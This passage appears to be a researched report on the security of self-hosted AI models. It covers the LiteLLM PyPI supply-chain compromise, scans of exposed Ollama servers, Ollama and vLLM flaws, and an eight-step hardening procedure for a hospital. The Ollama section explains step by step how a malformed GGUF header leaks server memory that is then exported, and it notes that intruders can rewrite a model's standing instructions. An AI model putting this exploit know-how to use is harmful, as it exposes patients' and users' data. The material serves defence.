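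Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how the attackers probably got in. LiteLLM's release system used Trivy, which scans software for security problems, and automatically accepted whichever version it received. A compromised version ran in the same environment as the rest of the release process, where it could read the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers then uploaded their own packages directly to PyPI.

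FutureSearch discovered the malware partly by luck. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* explains that a mistake in the malware made it copy itself until it crashed one of the company's computers. The attackers flooded the public discussion of the problem with posts from automated accounts and used a maintainer's account to close the discussion. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recorded the closure that afternoon and warned that the attackers had very likely taken over the author's accounts.

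The accounts disagree about how long people could download the packages. LiteLLM says it was about 40 minutes. Integrity360 puts the first upload at 10:39 UTC and PyPI's quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours later. The longer figure fits better with the discovery of the malware at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the program before 16:00 to check.

In both incidents, the malicious packages had the right name and came from the official registry, so checking the name and source would not have helped. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because LiteLLM had pinned its dependencies, allowing only the exact versions it listed. LiteLLM has since begun signing its images. Signatures can expose packages that a thief uploads with a stolen registry password, but not if the signing key is stored with that password.

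### Servers that strangers can reach

Once the buyer has the files, it has to prevent unauthorized access to the server that runs them, which many owners fail to do. The best evidence concerns Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. Its interface has no built-in login. An ordinary installation accepts requests only from the same machine, but the container image, as it is usually run, accepts them from any network the machine is connected to.

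Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned public IPv4 addresses daily for a year to find servers answering on Ollama's usual port. Other counts use different methods. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) describes a one-day snapshot covering all ports, and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* adds up scans from 293 days. The blogger insecurestack (2026), in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives by far the largest figure for a single point in time but does not explain where it comes from.

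| Source | Date | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | September 2025 | Servers on one day, after removing likely decoys | 10,600 |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 February 2026 | Addresses on one day | 16,059 |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | All addresses seen during the year | 152,137 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | All servers seen, including a persistent core of 23,000 | 175,108 |
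| insecurestack | April 2026 | Servers in one search of Shodan | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Servers "currently exposed", method not given | About 300,000 |

The totals over many months are about ten times the daily counts because servers come and go and because one server can appear under several addresses. A quarter of the addresses Xu and colleagues found appeared on only one day. The number of servers open at any one time is therefore probably in the low tens of thousands.

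Two errors affect the estimate in opposite directions. Censys found more than a quarter of its servers on unusual ports, which a scan of the usual port misses. If the same share applied in February 2026, the 16,059 addresses would imply a total of over 21,000. But Censys also discarded about half of its original 21,100 as likely decoys set up to observe attackers. Some of the addresses that Xu and colleagues counted may be decoys too. The most common Ollama version they saw was 0.1.33, from 2024, the last before a well-known flaw was fixed, and anyone setting up a decoy has good reason to make it look vulnerable.

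When Censys sent two harmless questions to the 10,600 open servers it had found, only about 1,500 answered at least one. But insecurestack confirmed on its own machine that anyone who can reach the interface can also delete a model without a password, and noted that they can create models with their own standing instructions. A hospital might not notice that somebody had replaced the instructions its model follows when writing summaries. SentinelLABS found that 48 per cent of the servers it saw offered tool-calling, which lets a model operate other software. An intruder may be able to use such a model to reach files or databases.

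Owners rarely patch these servers. For five known flaws, Xu and colleagues identified the addresses running an affected version and checked them again on the last day of the study. Owners had upgraded the servers at only 0.43 to 2.90 per cent of those addresses. Between 30 and 65 per cent of the addresses had disappeared, and some of their owners may have installed the fix and moved to a new address. Even so, the figures are far worse than those for delays in patching network equipment. The share of servers running old versions fell for most of the flaws, mainly because new servers came with newer software.

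### Flaws in inference software

A recent flaw in Ollama shows that a model file can be used in an attack even if it contains no code. The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10 in GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws, and affects every Ollama version before 0.17.1.

Ollama uses model files in a format called GGUF, which, like safetensors, describes each table in a header. Older versions of Ollama didn't check that a file contained as much data as its header declared, so an attacker could steal data from the server's memory with three requests and no password. Suppose an attacker uploads a file whose header declares one million numbers of 2 bytes each but which contains only 1,000. When the attacker tells the server to make a model from it, the server reads the file's 2,000 bytes and then almost 2 million bytes of the memory that follows, which may include passwords, system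 prompts and other people's conversations. The server saves all this as part of the new model, and the attacker then tells it to send the model to a machine of the attacker's choosing.

The fix became public on 25 February 2026, but the official entry describing the flaw appeared 68 days later, on 4 May. During that time, an attacker could have compared the old and new code to find the flaw, while a hospital that relied on official entries would have had no warning. CISA's assessment, added the same day as the entry, recorded no known attacks.

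The software that large organisations use has serious flaws too. In 2025 the developers of vLLM, a popular inference program for busy servers, fixed a flaw rated 10 out of 10 for severity (CVE-2025-32444). An optional component that moves data between servers accepted pickled data over unprotected network connections, so anyone who could reach those connections could run code on the server. Banning pickle files from the model store would not have protected a buyer that used this component.

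### A procedure for a hospital with four servers

The main official guidance on running somebody else's AI model is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries published in April 2024. It is for organisations that run externally developed systems on their own premises or in private clouds, and advises them to check files with hashes and signatures, test new models in a separate area before use, restrict access, keep logs and install updates. The agencies followed it in May 2025 with *AI Data Security*, which covers poisoned and altered data. Their December 2025 document on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, advises operators to keep people in charge of decisions and to plan for the AI's failure.

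None of these documents is written for a small buyer. The following procedure applies their advice to a hospital that runs its model on four servers. The hospital needs three of them at busy times and keeps the fourth for tests and as a spare.

1. Make an inventory. For each server, the hospital records the model and its hash, the inference program, every package with its exact version, the credentials stored there and the person responsible. After the May attack, Mistral AI told customers to search installed packages, build caches, container images and private copies of the registries. With an inventory that search is short.

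2. Isolate the servers. They go on their own section of the network and accept requests only from a gateway. A member of staff then tries to reach them from outside the hospital, because a single setting can open a server that everyone believes is private.

3. Control access. Doctors sign in to the gateway with their normal hospital accounts and can only send requests. Two named administrators can add, delete or export models, using separate accounts. For anyone who cannot yet install the Ollama fix, GCVE recommends requiring a login for the functions that create and export models.

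4. Limit outgoing connections. The servers may contact the hospital's log store and its own store of approved packages, and nothing else. This one rule would have interrupted three of the attacks described above. The Mistral package could not have downloaded its second program, the LiteLLM package could not have sent off the passwords, and the Ollama attacker could not have exported the stolen memory to an outside machine.

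5. Keep logs on a separate machine that the model's administrators cannot alter. The logs should show who sent each request, when, and to which version of the model. They should also show every administrative action and every blocked outgoing connection. The full text of requests contains patients' details, so the hospital keeps it only where it has a clear reason, and deletes it on a fixed date.

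6. Install updates in stages. New versions go first to the internal store, then to the spare server, where staff run the model on a fixed set of old cases and compare the summaries. The other three servers follow one at a time. Dholakia and Jaff plan a waiting period before LiteLLM adopts new versions of other people's packages. A wait of seven days would have avoided both contaminated releases, which were available for only hours. The hospital has to skip the wait for a fix to a flaw that attackers are already using.

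7. Prepare to go back. The hospital keeps the last working combination of model, program and settings, with its hashes, and practises restoring it. Going back also restores old flaws, so a server running an old version may need tighter isolation until a corrected version is ready. Doctors also need a way to work if all four servers are down.

8. Write down whom to call. The list includes the model's publisher, the supplier of the inference program, the national cybersecurity agency and the hospital's data-protection officer. In the EU, the hospital normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. It should not depend on a project's public discussion page, since the LiteLLM attackers managed to close one. If malicious code has run on a server, staff replace every credential that the server could read.

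Rules 2 and 4 give the most protection for the least work and should come first if the hospital cannot do everything at once. They do not depend on anyone recognising a new threat in time. But they do little against a dishonest employee or an intruder already inside the hospital's network, so the logins and logs are also important.

### Whether data is safer inside the building

Buyers often choose self-hosting because they believe their data is safer if it never leaves the building. Self-hosting does remove some risks. When a hospital runs a model itself, an outside host's staff cannot read its requests, a break-in at the host cannot expose them, and a foreign court cannot order the host to hand them over. If the hospital isolates the system well and its restrictions on outgoing connections work, it can be more confident about where patients' details go than it could be with any promise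 from a host.

But data that stays inside is only as safe as the server that holds it. The owners of the exposed Ollama servers also hosted their own models, and many left them open to strangers. Cyera lists healthcare among the fields most at risk from the Ollama flaw, because requests there can contain patients' records. Cyera has an interest in the warning, since its product is meant to protect such data, but the flaw does leak other users' conversations as the company describes.

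These counts do not show that self-hosting is more dangerous overall. Many of the servers may belong to hobbyists who store nothing confidential on them, and scans cannot detect a well-isolated server, such as one in a hospital. Hosting providers also have breaches. A fair test would compare how often similar organisations lose data when they self-host and when they use a provider, but nobody seems to have published one.

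Whether a buyer can maintain the system safely probably depends on its staff. Someone has to configure firewalls, maintain Linux and the graphics drivers, understand how Python packages depend on one another, read security notices, and recognise when an update has made the medical summaries worse. Someone also has to be available at night. If two people share that duty, each is on call for 26 weeks a year, and if one resigns, the other is always on call. The same team could look after 40 servers almost as easily as four, so the burden is heaviest for small buyers.

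A large hospital that already runs its own patient-record system has most of these skills and can reasonably expect to protect its data better by keeping the model in-house. A small clinic with one part-time technician probably cannot, and would do better with a hosted service whose contract covers medical data, or with a machine that a vendor operates at the clinic, if it can find one it can afford.
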